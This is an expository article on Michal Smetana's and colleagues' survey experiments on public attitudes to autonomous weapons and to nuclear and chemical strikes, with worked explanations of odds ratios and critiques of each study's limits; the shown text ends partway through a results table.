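# Michal Smetana's survey experiments on public attitudes to killer robots and nuclear weapons

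## Who Michal Smetana is and how his survey experiments work

Michal Smetana is a Czech scholar of international relations at Charles University in Prague. He studies public attitudes to the use of force, especially the conditions under which ordinary people accept nuclear, chemical or autonomous weapons. His main method is the survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign respondents different versions of a text to see how the differences affect their answers.

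Smetana received his doctorate from Charles University in 2017, according to his *Academic CV*, and spent 2019–2020 at Stanford University on a Fulbright fellowship, with a project on the moral foundations of international security. He has directed the Peace Research Center Prague since 2020 and also heads one of its working groups, the Experimental Lab for International Security Studies. He has held a European Research Council Starting Grant since September 2024, according to the centre's profile *Michal Smetana*. The grant funds a project on public opinion in military alliances. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, it examines how people in NATO countries form views on defending an ally and how those views affect decision-makers.

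Most of his publications concern nuclear weapons, but he also studies autonomous weapons with Ondřej Rosendorf and Marek Vranka. His CV from 2024 lists about thirty articles in academic journals, two of them on autonomous weapons. Anja Dahlmann joined the team for a third experiment, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), which covers four countries. Rosendorf is the first author of all three. The subject also fits the plans of the centre, whose *Research areas* page lists emerging disruptive technologies as one of four priorities for 2024–2029.

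### Autonomous weapons and the polls about them

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", and diplomats and scholars often write LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapon systems. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, give the Israeli Harpy as an example. The Harpy is a loitering munition, roughly a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. It detects the signals of enemy radars and dives onto them, and once it has found a target that matches its programmed parameters, the people who launched it can no longer call it off. A remote-controlled drone may also navigate, land or refuel by itself, but a human pilot decides what it hits. The definition therefore turns on who picks the target, and a largely automated aircraft can fall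 outside it. (The Harpy hunts radars. Most of the public argument is about machines that would pick out people.)

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, ran an early survey on autonomous weapons in May 2013 through the polling firm YouGov. Carpenter (2013) reports in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* that 55% of the American respondents opposed the trend toward completely autonomous weapons in war, 39% strongly and 16% somewhat. About a quarter were in favour and 18% were unsure. She added in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013) that people with military ties were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed.

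The polling company Ipsos later put a similar question to people in many countries on behalf of the campaign for a ban. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) reports that 61% were opposed in late 2018, up from 56% in January 2017. Ipsos's *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) again gives an average of 61%, this time across 28 countries, for a poll two years later. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, gives 62% for the same poll. Views in that poll varied widely by country, with 76% of respondents in Sweden opposed and 56% in India supporting the weapons. The samples from India, China, Brazil and several other countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

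More recent figures suggest milder opposition. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 and asked how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Fully autonomous killing was rated least appropriate in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Their question described a defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, whereas Ipsos asked about the use of such weapons in war generally. Some of the difference in results may come from this wording and some from the years between the surveys, but the figures alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

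### What a poll question leaves mixed together

Answers to a question about autonomous weapons combine views on autonomy with views on weapons, as Horowitz (2016) points out in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*. A pacifist who takes the Ipsos poll, for example, will answer "strongly oppose", but would have answered the same way about a rifle. Rosendorf and colleagues likewise warn that the polls may reflect general pacifism. Carpenter and Ipsos both explained to respondents that a human controls today's drones, but neither asked how people felt about those drones, so nobody can tell how much of the 55% or 61% opposition is due to the lack of human control.

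Some data support this worry. Jungherr and colleagues also measured how hawkish their respondents were, meaning how readily they accepted military force as necessary or justified. Respondents who scored one point higher on that seven-point measure were on average 0.17 points more favourable to military AI across the six uses, with views on AI and several other things held constant. Only one of the six uses was autonomous killing. Attitudes to force clearly affect answers about military technology, though we can infer little from this about how large the effect was in the older polls.

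It is also hard to tell from a poll why people oppose killer robots. In the 2020 survey, Ipsos asked opponents what concerned them and let them choose more than one answer. 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% that they would suffer technical failures. Fear of technical failure is a contingent objection, meaning that better technology could remove it, whereas the belief that no machine should kill is non-contingent. Somebody who chose both answers might or might not accept a weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier, so the answers don't show whether that person's opposition would last.

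### Horowitz's experiment and the quarrel over it

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, took up this problem in a 2016 article. He asked one group of Americans about autonomous weapons without context, much as Carpenter had done. Other groups first read about the circumstances, for example that the weapons would protect US troops. Some respondents read that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not.

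In the group given no context, 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. When the weapons offered a military advantage, support rose significantly and opposition weakened. Horowitz concluded that public opposition is "contextual" and that it was too early to say that the public conscience condemns these weapons.

Carpenter objected within weeks in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She thought it wrong to prompt people at all when the aim is to learn what they believe. She also pointed out that the scenarios described only advantages of the weapons, and no group read about robots that went haywire or slaughtered civilians. Horowitz replied that Carpenter's own survey had already shown that the public was opposed, so the informative test was whether good news about the weapons could shift that opposition. If it had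 not, that would have been strong evidence that the opposition was deep. He agreed that it was worth testing a condition in which the weapons perform worse.

Horowitz and Carpenter both have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. Horowitz showed that attitudes shift when people hear of a military benefit, but he did not show how far they would shift in the other direction. Accepting a weapon because it saves American soldiers is also not the same as saying that it is right. In a comment under Horowitz's reply, Carpenter explained that she objected only to drawing conclusions about the public conscience from this experiment, not to survey experiments in general. Horowitz also used a convenience sample, and support in his neutral group was about twelve points higher than in Carpenter's survey, although opponents outnumbered supporters in both.

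Ten years later, Horowitz describes the opposition as mixed. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two further surveys to sort people by whether their view was a moral conviction and whether it concerned the nature of the weapon or its results. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka had already varied that factor in their own experiments and found large effects.

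### How a survey experiment works

In an invented example, two hundred people read a short hypothetical scenario, which researchers call a vignette. A commander has to destroy an ammunition depot near a village and can send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The text explains the difference between the two. Everyone reads the same text up to this point.

A computer then randomly assigns each respondent to one of two groups of a hundred. The control group reads nothing more. The treatment group reads one more sentence, to the effect that the autonomous drone had mistaken fewer civilians for fighters in earlier missions. Everyone then answers the same outcome question: which drone should the commander use?

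Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of pacifists, engineers and *Terminator* fans in both groups, and does the same for people with any other trait, including traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups then answer differently by more than chance would produce, the extra sentence is the only plausible cause. Asking respondents to choose between two drones also helps, because someone who dislikes all air strikes dislikes both options, so the answer depends mainly on how the options differ. However, the choice shows only which drone a respondent prefers. Someone who picks the autonomous drone may still think that nobody should bomb the depot.

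The last step is the comparison. Say that 20 of the 100 people in the control group choose the autonomous drone, and 40 of the 100 in the treatment group. The share has gone up by 20 percentage points. Researchers often report the result as an odds ratio instead. The odds of an answer are the number of people who gave it divided by the number who did not:

- control group: 20/80 = 0.25
- treatment group: 40/60 = 0.67
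- odds ratio: 0.67/0.25, or about 2.7

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the sentence had put people off the autonomous drone. The number of people choosing that drone only doubled, even though the odds ratio was 2.7, because the ratio compares odds rather than numbers of people. It also doesn't show how many people chose the option to begin with. A rise from 2% to a little over 5% gives the same odds ratio, though hardly anyone has changed their choice. Odds ratios are therefore best read alongside the plain percentages, especially when few people chose the option to begin with.

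Chance also affects the result, because another random assignment would have put different people in each group. With a hundred people per group, the 95% confidence interval around the odds ratio of 2.7 runs from about 1.4 to 5.0, which excludes 1, so the effect is statistically significant by the usual standard. With only twenty people per group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 11, and the result would be compatible with either no effect or a huge one. Researchers usually calculate the odds ratios in published studies with logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes that can also account for age, education or political views. In a randomised study, those extra variables are included mostly to improve precision and as a check.

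Real experiments have more groups than this and a few safeguards. Rosendorf and colleagues, for instance, asked respondents to recall the percentage risk they had read about, to check that they had noticed it. They also asked people to explain their choice in their own words, which partly restores the open question that Carpenter prefers. The team preregistered the four-country experiment, filing its hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand so that it could not pick the most favourable comparison afterwards.

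The experiments measure how a piece of information affects the preference people state. The starting point is the baseline aversion, which is the opposition people express when they hear nothing about how the two weapons compare. The differences between groups show the attitude's elasticity, or how far it moves when the information changes. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but whether the participants resemble the country as a whole depends on how the researchers recruited them.

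People might behave differently in a real war. Respondents spend a few minutes on a scenario that has no consequences for them, on a subject most have hardly thought about. Horowitz concedes that many of their answers may be what the political scientist John Zaller called non-attitudes, opinions made up on the spot. In a real war, they would repeatedly hear the same facts from politicians and journalists who disagree about them, and they would see pictures of the dead.

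People might also not believe the facts. In a vignette, the researchers state that one drone makes fewer mistakes, and respondents are supposed to accept it. Carpenter cites work by the political scientist Sarah Kreps on American polls about drone strikes, many of which assumed that the strikes were legal and effective. Support fell when Kreps asked without those assumptions, and it fell further when the questions mentioned civilian casualties. Outside a survey, the claim that an autonomous weapon spares civilians would come from a defence ministry or a manufacturer, and people could doubt it.

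## Experiments on autonomous weapons, 2022 to 2026

In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave US citizens scenarios in which a military strike killed civilians, and varied how autonomous the weapon was. The more autonomous the weapon, the less respondents approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it was. But the degree of autonomy did not affect how much they blamed the commanders and operators. The experiment is older than the article, since *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Judgements* (2019) has the same abstract.

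Blame stayed constant, so a feeling that nobody would answer for the deaths is unlikely to explain why approval fell. Respondents may instead have thought it reckless to send a machine that could not tell civilians from fighters, or wrong for a machine to kill anybody. The team's next experiment tried to separate these reasons.

### Three objections to autonomous weapons

*Algorithmic Aversion?* takes three common objections to autonomous weapons and turns each into a hypothesis that a survey can test.

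One objection is that the weapons will cause accidents, above all by mistaking civilians for fighters. There are some grounds for this, since the Patriot missile defence system has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Defenders of autonomy reply that a machine doesn't have to protect itself when it is unsure what it is looking at, and that it feels no fear or anger. This objection depends on how accurate the weapons are. If it explains people's opposition, they should accept an autonomous weapon once they learn that it makes fewer mistakes than a human. But they might not, because psychologists have found that people often reject an algorithm even when it outperforms human experts, and that they forgive human errors more readily than a machine's.

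Another objection concerns responsibility. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* retells an example by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which an intelligent aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It seems unfair to punish a commander who could neither foresee nor control this, and the machine is not a moral agent that could be guilty. Critics answer that commanders and programmers would be accountable if they had not done what was necessary to prevent the harm, much as officers already are for their soldiers. The objection is contingent for people who only want somebody to be liable, since a law could settle that in advance, but not for those who think that only a person who controlled the killing can justly be punished for it.

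The objection from human dignity is non-contingent, meaning that it does not depend on how well the technology works. On this view, a machine treats its victims as data points, does not understand what killing means, and leaves them no one whose humanity they could appeal to. Critics reply that it may make no difference to the victims whether a human or a machine kills them, and that human soldiers often behave badly too. If the public shares the objection, the people who care most about dignity should be the least willing to accept autonomous weapons.

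### The choice between two drones

The team surveyed 999 American adults in June 2022 through Prolific, an online platform that pays study participants. Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a nearby village, and its commander could attack with either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. The text explained the difference between the two. Either drone would keep UN troops out of danger but might kill civilians misidentified as targets.

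Respondents then read one of five versions of the remaining text. The control version gave no further information. The other four cited data from previous operations on how often each drone misidentified civilians as insurgents. The team kept these percentages low because a strike that was very likely to kill civilians might have seemed indiscriminate whatever the weapon. It based them partly on figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which suggest that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes is a civilian.

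| Version | What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Respondents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing specific | 216 | 16 (7.4%) |
| Equal risk | Same for both drones | 202 | 28 (13.9%) |
| Equal risk + responsibility | Same for both, and officers would be accountable for unlawful killings | 189 | 31 (16.4%) |
| Unequal risk | Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 188 | 117 (62.2%) |
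| Highly unequal risk | Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 204 | 137 (67.2%) |

The article reports that 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone, and it gives the differences between groups as odds ratios. The counts in the table are calculated from those ratios and the group sizes, and no other whole numbers fit. In the control group, 16 people chose the autonomous drone and 200 did not, so the odds were 0.08. The odds in the equal-risk group were 2.01 times as high, at 0.16, or 28 people against 174. When the autonomous drone was modestly safer, the odds were 10.24 times those in the equal-risk group, at 1.65, or 117 people against 71. The share of respondents choosing it rose from 14% to 62%, or about four and a half times.

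Making the autonomous drone much safer, rather than modestly safer, had little additional effect. The difference was 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval from about −5 to 14), with an odds ratio of 1.24, and was not statistically significant. A large safety advantage may persuade somewhat more people than a small one, but this added effect is far smaller than the 48-point increase from the small advantage.

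Respondents as a group showed a strong aversion to the autonomous drone, but it was highly sensitive to the risk to civilians. If people cared only about that risk, those told the risks were equal should have split about evenly between the drones, but 86% chose the human pilot. Most of that 86% cannot have had a very strong preference, since a modest difference in risk was enough to reverse the majority. Roughly half of all respondents seem to want a human pilot only if it doesn't put more civilians in danger.

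A third of the respondents in the last group still chose the remote-controlled drone, even though they had read that it was much more likely to hit civilians. Some may not have believed the figures, and others may think that a human should make the decision even if that puts more civilians at risk, but their choice alone doesn't show which reason they had.

### What people expect from an autonomous drone

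The rise from 7% to 14% suggests that some people assume an autonomous drone is less accurate unless they hear otherwise. This is the weakest of the experimental effects, and it was no longer significant when the team weighted the sample to resemble the US population or when they excluded respondents who could not recall the risk percentage.

A separate survey of 300 Americans supports the same explanation more directly. Respondents read the control version and estimated each drone's risk of misidentification. Their estimates averaged about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone were about 3.6% higher for each percentage point of difference in its favour. Over the average gap of 18 points, this compounds to an odds ratio of about 1.9, close to the 2.01 that the experiment found when people were told the risks were equal.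 The match may be partly luck, because the experimental estimate is imprecise, but beliefs about accuracy could plausibly account for the whole of that first rise.

They could not explain all of the aversion, because people in this survey who thought the two drones were about equally risky still tended to choose the human pilot.

Respondents estimated that even the human pilot would do far worse than the one-in-eight figure that guided the team. The treatments therefore probably changed the perceived difference between the drones and also made both look safer than people had assumed. This matters little for the jump from 14% to 62%, since both of those groups read risk figures, but it makes the comparison with the control group harder to interpret.

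When the team asked people to explain their choice, most of those in the control group who preferred the remote-controlled drone mentioned errors. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet." The "yet" suggests an objection to AI as it stood in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Opinions about what AI can do may have changed a good deal since then.

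### Accountability

Telling people that officers would be held accountable made no clear difference. Among respondents who read that the risks were equal, 14% chose the autonomous drone without this assurance and 16% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team repeated the comparison in a larger sample and again found no effect. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice.

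In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, most respondents saw a responsibility gap. When asked to compare the two drones on a list of points, 57% thought it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. Respondents who held these views were still no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone.

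*Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* found that people blamed the humans no less when a machine picked the target, while most people in the later survey thought responsibility was harder to assign in that case. Both findings can hold because the two studies asked about different things. Somebody can blame a commander fully for sending an autonomous weapon and still expect a court to have trouble convicting him. The later survey also presented the drones side by side, which encourages people to look for differences they might not think of when judging a single strike.

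Both studies suggest that concerns about accountability have little effect on public support for autonomous weapons. In the earlier experiment, approval fell although blame did not, and in the later one, neither an assurance of accountability nor doubts about it affected which drone people chose. Responsibility may still matter to the public in other ways. The assurance was a brief statement about unnamed officers, and people who distrust military justice had little reason to be reassured by it.

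### Dignity and the morality of killing by machine

The evidence on dignity is weaker because the team could not vary it at random. Changing the wording of a vignette cannot change whether killing by algorithm violates human dignity. The team therefore surveyed the same respondents again a month later, reaching 836 of them, and measured how much they cared about dignity. Respondents rated how far they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also read about a government planning to execute prisoners with an autonomous machine, and said whether this would be a more serious violation of the prisoners' dignity. Each person's score was the average of the three answers, on a scale from 1 to 6.

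People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. However, this relationship did not hold when the team weighted the sample, and it was not significant among respondents who had read that the autonomous drone was safer. The team infers that many people set aside their concerns about dignity when civilian lives are at stake.

The score is also a doubtful measure of dignity. Agreeing that only humans should kill humans is close to opposing autonomous weapons, so its correlation with choosing the human pilot is unsurprising. The team also did not assign these beliefs at random, so people with high scores may differ from the rest in other ways that influence their choice.

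The comparison survey of 1,037 people suggests that the moral objection is real but that "dignity" is the wrong word for it. While 71% saw no difference between the drones in terms of human dignity, 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill somebody than for a human pilot to do it, and these people were more likely to choose the remote-controlled drone. Nobody used the word "dignity" in the written explanations, but one respondent thought that killing "needs to be done by human hands" and others said that computers lack compassion.

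The team also tested eight possible reasons against each other, using answers from about 160 people in this survey. Three predicted who would choose the autonomous drone: believing that it would misidentify fewer civilians, that it was more likely to accomplish the mission, and that killing by computer was more ethical. Dignity, cost, legal accountability, moral responsibility and the effect on leaders' readiness to use force did not. With so few people, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect of any of these five. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence, in which contingent objections are the most common but a sizeable minority still has a non-contingent one.

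### Weak points of the 2022 survey

The 62% who chose a modestly safer autonomous drone preferred it but did not necessarily support using it. Respondents could at first answer "neither", but then had to pick one of the drones, and the main results count that forced pick. An appendix reports a separate analysis that keeps "neither" as a middle category.

The forced comparison also helps explain why the control group's 7% is so low. In Ipsos's 26-country poll, 24% of Americans supported the use of autonomous weapons. A person can support such weapons in general and still want a human pilot when one is available.

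Carpenter's criticism of Horowitz in Duck of Minerva partly applies here, because none of the five versions describes an autonomous drone that makes more mistakes than a human. But adding such a version would probably have changed little. Respondents who read nothing about relative risk already tended to assume that the autonomous drone was worse, and only 7% chose it, so the share could hardly have fallen further.

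A more serious problem is the source of the error rates, which the text attributed to previous operations with both drones. A country deciding whether to deploy its first autonomous weapons would have no such record to show doubters. The experiment shows what people prefer once they accept that the machine is safer, but not how easily they could be convinced that it is.

The sample was not fully representative either. The team set quotas for gender and party, but 63% of respondents had a university degree, compared with 48% in the census figures it cites, and there were too few political independents. The large effect of relative risk remained after weighting and the other checks, so the make-up of the sample is unlikely to have created it. The exact percentages are less reliable. The survey also did not measure opinion outside the United States, and few Americans have any sympathy for the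 enemy it described, Boko Haram. Respondents might be less willing to let a machine choose its targets among the conscripts of an ordinary army.

### The same question in four countries

The team addressed the last two doubts in a preregistered experiment with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers again varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong targets, and also whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, lists the paper as *Mind over Metal*, in the journal *International Studies Quarterly*.

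According to the Peace Research Center Prague, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Overall, Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more than respondents in the other three countries did.

The most important of these results is that people in all four countries responded to risk in much the same way. The sensitivity the team found in 2022 could have been peculiar to Americans, who have had two decades of news about their own country's drone strikes. Germany and Brazil have no comparable history, and China has a very different political system and press. The similar responses make it more likely that the effect is general, although four countries are still a small selection.

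The lack of a statistically significant difference between the terrorist group and the aggressive state counts against the suspicion that the word "terrorist" had inflated acceptance of autonomous weapons in earlier American experiments. But both enemies were in the wrong, so the comparison doesn't show how people would react if their own country had started the war, or if the two sides were equally to blame. There may also be a difference too small for the experiment to detect.

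The higher support in China is harder to explain and does not match the earlier Ipsos poll, in which 32% of Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons, fewer than the 36% in Brazil, and 60% opposed them, more than the 52% in the United States. Attitudes in China may have changed since 2018, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. The questions also differed. Ipsos asked about the weapons in general, whereas the experiment described a particular conflict with an enemy who was clearly in the wrong. A country's rank in one survey is therefore a poor guide to its rank in another. The evidence for the effect of risk information is stronger because it comes from comparisons between randomly assigned groups within each country.

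## Experiments on nuclear and chemical weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and scholars disagree about why. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald thinks that a nuclear taboo has developed, a widely shared sense that using them is unthinkable, whatever the military benefit. Some American decision-makers once considered it plausible to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield in a limited war, or to threaten a nuclear response to a conventional attack, but Tannenwald (2005) writes in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that these have become "practically unthinkable policy options". Other scholars see only a prudent tradition, which leaders follow because they fear the consequences of breaking it.

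In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) used a survey experiment to test whether Americans hold a taboo against using nuclear weapons. People who hold such a taboo should reject a nuclear strike even when it would work better than the alternative. But respondents who read about an al-Qaeda affiliate tended to prefer a nuclear strike when it was more likely to succeed than a conventional one. Press and colleagues concluded that the public's aversion is weak and that people judge nuclear strikes mainly by their military usefulness. Those who objected were also mostly worried about consequences, fearing a precedent that could lead to nuclear strikes on the United States. Sagan and Valentino (2017) reported that a majority of Americans would back a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

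Smetana and the political scientist Carmen Wunderlich reviewed this debate in a collection of short contributions, *Nonuse of Nuclear Weapons in World Politics* (2021). They refer to a "third generation" of taboo research in the subtitle and credit Press and colleagues in the abstract with giving the field new impetus. Smetana's own experiments extend the survey method to other countries and to chemical weapons.

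### Deviance as a label

Smetana's book *Nuclear Deviance* (2020) is the theoretical part of his work and relies on case studies of Iran, North Korea and India rather than surveys. In *H-Diplo Review Essay 290*, the political scientist Or Rabinowitz (2020) explains that Smetana treats deviance as a label that states attach to one another and then argue about. The rules of the nuclear order are vague, so states can keep contesting what counts as normal behaviour. Above-ground nuclear tests, for example, were once acceptable and later became deviant. When powerful states succeed in imposing the label, the stigma becomes part of the accused state's identity, and that state must find a way to live with it or get rid of it.

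Governments around the world condemned India's nuclear tests in 1998, and India became a nuclear deviant. But it was a rising power, and the United States wanted closer relations. American diplomats portrayed India as a responsible nuclear state and worked to change the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of countries that export nuclear technology, in its favour. Most governments came to see India as a legitimate nuclear power, even though it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, or the treaty banning nuclear tests. South Korea and Egypt, unlike Iran and North Korea, were never treated as rogues, although other states found that they had broken their treaty commitments.

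Rabinowitz's main criticism is that the United States plays a decisive part in all three cases but only a small part in the theory. Smetana acknowledges its "key importance", but the cases don't show whether other countries could label a state deviant, or remove that label, against American wishes. A sceptic could also argue that the Indian case has a simpler explanation, in which American interests drove events and the language of deviance came afterwards.

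The book is about how governments see each other, but the image of the "rogue state" also appears in Smetana's surveys of the public.

### Russian attitudes before and during the war in Ukraine

President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine has argued that the Russian government would not break the nuclear taboo for fear of losing broad support at home. Smetana had some evidence on this from 2021, before the invasion, when he and Michal Onderco, a professor of international relations at Erasmus University Rotterdam, ran a survey experiment in Russia about an imaginary war with NATO in the Baltics. Their article on it, *From Moscow with a Mushroom Cloud?*, came out in 2023. In the survey, 28% of respondents agreed with a decision by their government to launch a nuclear strike against NATO.

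Smetana and Onderco returned to the question in June 2024 with an experiment in the monthly survey of the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation. *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2024) describes a representative sample of 1,600 adults in 137 settlements, from Moscow to small villages in Siberia and the Far East. Respondents read that Russia was about to lose a war and that its government was considering a particular nuclear response.

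| Survey | Nuclear option | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Strike against NATO in a war in the Baltics | 28% |
| 2024 | Limited strike on a NATO base in Poland, to avoid defeat in the Baltics | 29% |
| 2024 | Strike on a military target in Ukraine, to avoid losing Crimea | about 28% |
| 2024 | Explosion over the Black Sea as a demonstration | 36% |

Support for a nuclear strike on NATO had hardly changed. Smetana told Charles University's Forum Radio that he and his colleagues had expected the idea to have become more normal to the public after two years of officials and television pundits talking about nuclear strikes.

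The figures are stronger evidence against a large change than against a small one. Even if all 1,600 people had read the Polish scenario, the margin of error on the 29% would be about two percentage points either way, and it would be wider if the researchers divided the sample among the scenarios. The 2021 figure has its own margin of error, so a rise or fall of three or four points could have gone unnoticed.

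Smetana and Onderco published the full analysis in 2025 in the *Journal of Global Security Studies* as "Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too", a title adapted from a Sting song about the Cold War. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, they explain the stability in Russian attitudes by two changes that may have cancelled each other out. Russians had become more used to the idea of nuclear use, but also more worried that NATO would retaliate. In that case, overall support could change if people stopped believing NATO's threats.

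Respondents rejected a nuclear strike on Ukraine about as often as one on Poland, even though Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no NATO guarantee. In their 2024 article, Smetana and Onderco conclude from this that fear of retaliation cannot be the whole reason for the aversion. That seems right, but respondents may also have expected NATO to respond to a strike on Ukraine. The comparison would be more telling with a scenario in which nobody could plausibly strike back.

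Levada's ordinary polls, which ask whether the use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine could be justified, give less stable results. Free Russia Forum's *Nearly 40% of Russians approved of a nuclear strike on Ukraine* (2024) reports that 29% thought so in April 2023, 34% in July 2024 and 39% that November. Alexei Levinson, a sociologist at Levada, blamed the rise on frightening talk from the Russian leadership. Kohanets's *Three-Quarters of Russians Endorse War in Ukraine, 24% Back Nuclear Strike* reports that the share then fell to 24% in June 2025. Smetana and Onderco consider such questions vague, and a respondent could well think a nuclear strike justifiable in some circumstances but reject the one in the vignette. Even so, a fifteen-point swing in seven months suggests that their June 2024 survey measured opinion at one moment, and they might have found more support that November.

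### Can Russians answer freely?

Russians can go to prison for criticising the war, so some may not tell an interviewer what they think. Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, tested this with a list experiment, in which researchers show people a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with, not which ones. A randomly chosen half of the sample sees one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of people who agree with that statement, without anyone having to admit it. Chapkovski and Schaub concluded that a significant share of Russians were probably hiding their true views of the war.

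Smetana and Onderco reply that Levada is independent and has a record of work for Western organisations and media. That is a good reason to trust the sampling and the figures, but respondents may still be afraid when a stranger asks about the war.

Fear is more likely to have made the survey understate aversion to nuclear use than overstate it, because respondents were asked whether they agreed with a decision by their own government. About seven in ten still disagreed, and some of the others may have agreed only out of caution. However, official statements on nuclear use have been more careful than the talk on television, so a cautious person may not have known which answer was safe.

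Fear is a bigger problem for the comparison over time. Repression in Russia worsened between 2021 and 2024. If more people were giving the answer they thought the authorities wanted, genuine support for nuclear use may have fallen while the reported figure stayed the same. Opponents of the war may also have become less willing to take part in surveys, which would raise reported support too. Both possibilities make it less certain that support was as stable as the two nearly identical percentages suggest, though neither supports the claim that nuclear talk has won Russians over. A list experiment on nuclear use itself would help to settle this.

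### Chemical weapons and moral values

If there is a taboo on nuclear weapons, people should object to them more than to other weapons. Chemical weapons are a demanding comparison because most people find them horrifying too, and an international treaty bans them outright.

Smetana and Vranka first made this comparison in a study of moral values. Moral foundations theory holds that people judge right and wrong by several kinds of values and differ in how much weight they give each. Some think mostly about harm and fairness, while others also care a good deal about the "binding" values of group loyalty, respect for authority and purity. Rathbun and Stein had applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *Greater Goods* and argued that such values need not act as rules that hold whatever the outcome.

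In *How moral foundations shape public approval of nuclear, chemical, and conventional strikes*, Smetana and Vranka (2021) ran two experiments comparing nuclear, chemical and conventional versions of a military strike. They also varied what respondents read about deaths on their own side and on the other side, and measured each person's moral values. Respondents were more averse to the chemical strike than to either of the others. The link between their moral values and their approval was much the same for all three weapons. Respondents' scores on the binding values affected how strongly they reacted to deaths on their own side.

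People's moral values predicted their views of nuclear and conventional strikes in similar ways, which is weak evidence against a special nuclear taboo. If people had a distinct moral objection to nuclear weapons, their values should have predicted their views of the two kinds of strike differently. But the questions used to measure moral foundations are very general and could easily miss a conviction that concerns nuclear weapons alone.

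Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) then looked more closely at the surprising result about chemical weapons in *The lesser evil?*, surveying 2,350 Americans and Britons about nuclear and chemical strikes. Respondents knew that nuclear weapons are more destructive and less discriminate, but were still more averse to chemical ones. In a follow-up study, people were much more likely to associate chemical weapons with terrorists and "rogue states", and nuclear weapons with modern powers.

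Like *Nuclear Deviance*, this explanation suggests that a weapon's reputation depends partly on who owns it. Americans and Britons may find it easier to imagine a nuclear strike as legitimate because their own governments have nuclear weapons. The follow-up shows that people make these associations, but not that the associations cause the aversion. To test that, researchers would have to change whom people associate with a weapon and see whether approval changes too.

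### A study that reversed the order

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) found that Americans object most to nuclear weapons. They surveyed 1,046 adults through Prolific in January 2023. Respondents imagined that Japan, an American ally, was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the US military was considering a strike on an enemy munitions factory.

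The team used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of an option at once. A computer randomly set four features of each strike, giving 72 possible strikes: the target country (China or Russia), one of six types of weapon, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each respondent saw ten pairs, rated both strikes in a pair from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one of them. Because the computer set each feature independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one with the others held constant.

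| Change in the strike | Effect on approval (points on the 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
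| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |

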